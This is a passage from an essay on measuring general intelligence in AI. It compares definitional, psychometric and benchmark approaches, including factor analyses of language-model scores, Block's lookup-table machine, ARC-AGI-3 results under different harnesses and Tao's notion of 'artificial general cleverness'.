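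Suppose we test two systems on 100 games. The first has played 98 of them a million times each and always wins those, but it can't learn the other two. The second has practised only five of the games. It loses its first 50 plays of any other game and wins every play after that. If each system plays every game 100 times, the first wins 98% of the time and the second 52.5%. Legg and Hutter's approach ranks the first system higher unless the two games it can't learn carry about half the weight. Chollet's ranks the second higher because it learned 95 new games from 50 plays each.

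A language model trained on nearly everything people have written could resemble the first system. In Legg and Hutter's sum, a finite number of simple environments carries almost all the weight, so a system that had practised only those would score close to the maximum, even though no system can practise every possible environment.

### Why test scores rise and fall together

Psychologists take a third approach and look for general intelligence in the pattern of people's test scores. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, *g*, was responsible. Researchers measure this pattern by finding a common factor, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), this factor typically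 accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that many small, independent abilities can produce the same pattern if each test draws on several of them. Suppose people have four abilities that vary independently and by the same amount, and that a person's score on each test is the sum of three:

| | Vocabulary | Memory | Arithmetic | Spatial sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
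| Test 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Test 2 | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Test 3 | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Test 4 | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Any two tests share two of their three abilities, so their scores have a correlation of 2/3. When *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the common factor accounts for this share of the variation:

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k} = \frac{1 + 3 \times \tfrac23}{4} = 75\%$$

That is more than researchers usually find in people, yet no ability contributes to all four tests. The common factor is the total of the four abilities. It is a useful summary of a person, but it doesn't cause anything.

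The correlations fit both Thomson's explanation and Spearman's, but an experiment could distinguish them. If we improved people's memory and nothing else, their scores would rise on every test except test 3. Improving a general ability would raise their scores on all four. This experiment is hard to do with people, but developers could do it with a model by training each copy on a different field and measuring how its performance changes in all the others.

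### Factor analyses of language models

Researchers have applied Spearman's method to language models, treating each model as a person who takes the tests. Krakauer analysed 19 models' scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, programming and science, and found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for another set of scores, although up to three factors were distinguishable from chance.

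Thomson's point applies to models at least as strongly as to people. A mathematics word problem requires reading and factual knowledge as well as arithmetic, so benchmarks overlap in what they test. Models also learn from much of the same web text, and each new generation usually has more data, more computing power and better training methods, which improve many skills at once. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that a model's release date predicted, and the common factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Release date only roughly indicates how much training a model had, so some of the remaining 77% may have the same cause.

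A common factor in models' scores doesn't prove that they have a general ability. Three models that consisted only of memorised answers could produce one. If the first had the answers to 10% of the questions in every subject, the second 50% and the third 90%, their scores would rise and fall together perfectly, and a single factor would account for all the variation, but none of the models could answer a question that wasn't on its list. Factor analysis measures how models differ from one another without showing how any of them produces its answers. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac, who found a common factor in 591 models, preferred to call it general achievement rather than intelligence.

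The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models in which text-prediction tests formed a separate factor.

Krakauer thinks models are becoming less alike in their strengths, and concludes that AI is developing towards many specialised abilities rather than a single general one. On four benchmarks, the common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models appeared. But the later group contained just four models, too few to confirm the change. Scores close to 100% also leave little variation to analyse. If every model answered every question correctly, there would be no common factor, but that would not show that the models had become less general.

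Krakauer also subtracted the common factor and examined what remained. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one. The average is weak evidence for this, because subtracting a factor that weights five tests about equally forces the average remaining correlation to about −1/4, whatever the models are like. The two correlations that stayed positive, between competition mathematics and advanced science and between school mathematics and programming, are more informative. Models therefore seem to differ in at least one way besides their overall level.

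### A machine that looks up every answer

The three memorising models are small versions of a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Its programmers write down every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next reply. It could pass any hour-long test of conversation, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking.

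In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses the machine to defend psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. If the machine and a thoughtful person would give equally sensible replies to everything a judge could type, and only the person is intelligent, then replies alone can't define intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this.

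Block's argument concerns what intelligence is. It doesn't show that answers are poor evidence of intelligence in practice, because nobody could build his machine, which looks up every reply in a list. If a judge asks 20 questions and has a million sensible choices each time, the list would need replies for 10¹²⁰ different sequences of questions, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Llama 3.1 405B could store only a tiny fraction of those replies, so a real system that handles such conversations well must work out most of its replies. Block can answer that the machine is conceivable, which is enough for a claim about definitions, but someone judging a real system needs only to know that the system isn't using such a list.

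The same calculation shows why some tests are much better than others. A system could pass a published benchmark of 1,000 questions with a list of 1,000 answers. A test's value depends on how many questions the testers could have asked, so they learn more from questions that are new or secret.

Ruling out a list doesn't show that a system has one general ability. OthelloGPT seems to work out its moves with many local rules, and the chess network tested on out-of-distribution boards may do the same. A language model could likewise fit thousands of separate methods, each covering a small range of questions, into a network of ordinary size.

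### Learning a new game from a few moves

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns tasks it hasn't practised. The first two versions consist of the coloured-grid puzzles that Zahavy discussed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.20 each. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry a year later solved 91.25%.

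ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve every game, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% when the test came out.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had almost completely solved ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets long.

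| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% ($26,098) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The later results in the table come from Faisal, who also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. Keeping its earlier reasoning affected its score much more than reasoning for longer did.

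Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the model less credit because of the gap. The headline goes too far, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. It lets the model keep its own earlier work, as human players do without special software. The standard harness is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but a low score on it may reflect poor note-taking rather than a failure to learn the rules.

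ARC Prize also measured how much experience Astra needed. It had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong.

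But Astra cost much more than people did. ARC Prize paid its participants about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The $18,817 it spent on Astra's best run would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts.

By Chollet's definition, we also have to count what Astra knew before it started. It took few actions in each game, but it had already learned from far more text than anyone could read, and outsiders don't know how many similar games it had practised on. *ARC Prize 2025* had warned that AI reasoning was still limited to areas that training covered well, which can contaminate a benchmark even if nobody trains on its questions. Astra learns new games of this kind efficiently, but we can't yet say how efficiently it turned its training into that ability.

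Systems built for the puzzles also do well, which suggests that a high score doesn't require broad intelligence. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs an open model on limited hardware and scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC-AGI-3's games, it tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Frieder attributes the system's success to many separate design and training choices, none of which was enough alone.

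Astra is more impressive in this respect because OpenAI didn't build it only for puzzles. When ARC Prize let it write code in a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Each program had a narrow use, but the model had worked out which programs it needed. So a system can have a general method for producing specialised programs, and whether it has one ability or many may depend on whether we mean the method or the programs.

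ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside them. According to Faisal, the next version of the benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can create new ideas.

### Strong at hard tasks, weak at easy ones

Progress on these tests has been uneven. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. The same month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines, yet did badly at puzzle games that ordinary people can finish.

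We wouldn't expect this of a person, because someone who can solve a famous mathematical problem can nearly always learn a simple game. But a lack of memory explains much of the model's failure. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and condense long histories, its score tripled. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. A lack of memory can make a capable system fail at an easy task, so such a failure doesn't prove that its success elsewhere was shallow.

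The best models lead on different tests, which would happen only by chance if a single ability determined every score. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 in robotics (79 to 75) and scientific research tasks, but behind it in physics reasoning and factual knowledge. These results fit Krakauer's finding that models differ in more than their overall level, though the gaps between the leaders are small compared with the gap between them and the models of 2023.

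### Cleverness and intelligence

In a December 2025 post, *I doubt that anything resembling genuine AGI is within reach*, Tao proposed a different name for what such systems have: "artificial general cleverness", the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat improvised means. Those means might involve chance or brute force, might be unreliable, and might come from tricks in the training data. According to The Decoder's report on the post, Tao thinks such methods can still succeed at many tasks, especially when strict checks remove the wrong answers.

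In people, cleverness and intelligence tend to go together, so we usually infer one from the other. Tao argued that the two are much less closely connected in AI tools, which developers often optimise for cleverness. If he is right, we can't make the same inference about these tools. He suggested treating the tools of the time as random generators of thoughts that are sometimes clever and often useful.

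Like Block, Tao judges a system partly by how it reaches its answers. That makes his distinction between cleverness and intelligence hard to apply from outside, and he didn't offer a way to measure it. One possible measure is reliability on unfamiliar problems, since improvised tricks should fail more often when the problem changes. Tao also wrote before the mathematical results of 2026, some of which fit poorly with the view that models generate one-off tricks. For example, mathematicians adapted the ideas in the unit distance proof to another problem. According to OpenAI Academy, by March 2026 Tao was using AI for more mathematical tasks than a year earlier, but still found it unreliable in some directions while it improved dramatically in others.

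Bubeck, now at OpenAI, took the opposite view in 2023, when he and his colleagues argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 already showed a form of general intelligence because it could solve new tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. Chollet's objection applies here, since success in many fields may reflect training data from many fields. The objection was strong against GPT-4, which outsiders tested mostly on familiar kinds of question, but it is weaker against a model that learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need.

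A defender can also use Thomson's argument against the sceptics. If people's test scores come from many small abilities, people may not have a single general ability either, yet we still call them generally intelligent. Showing that a model is a collection of separate skills would then not be enough to deny that it is generally intelligent. The sceptic would have to show that the model's skills combine less well than a person's on new tasks. They combine at least as well on ARC-AGI-3, but there is no comparable measurement for open-ended work, where nobody has fixed the goal or the rules.
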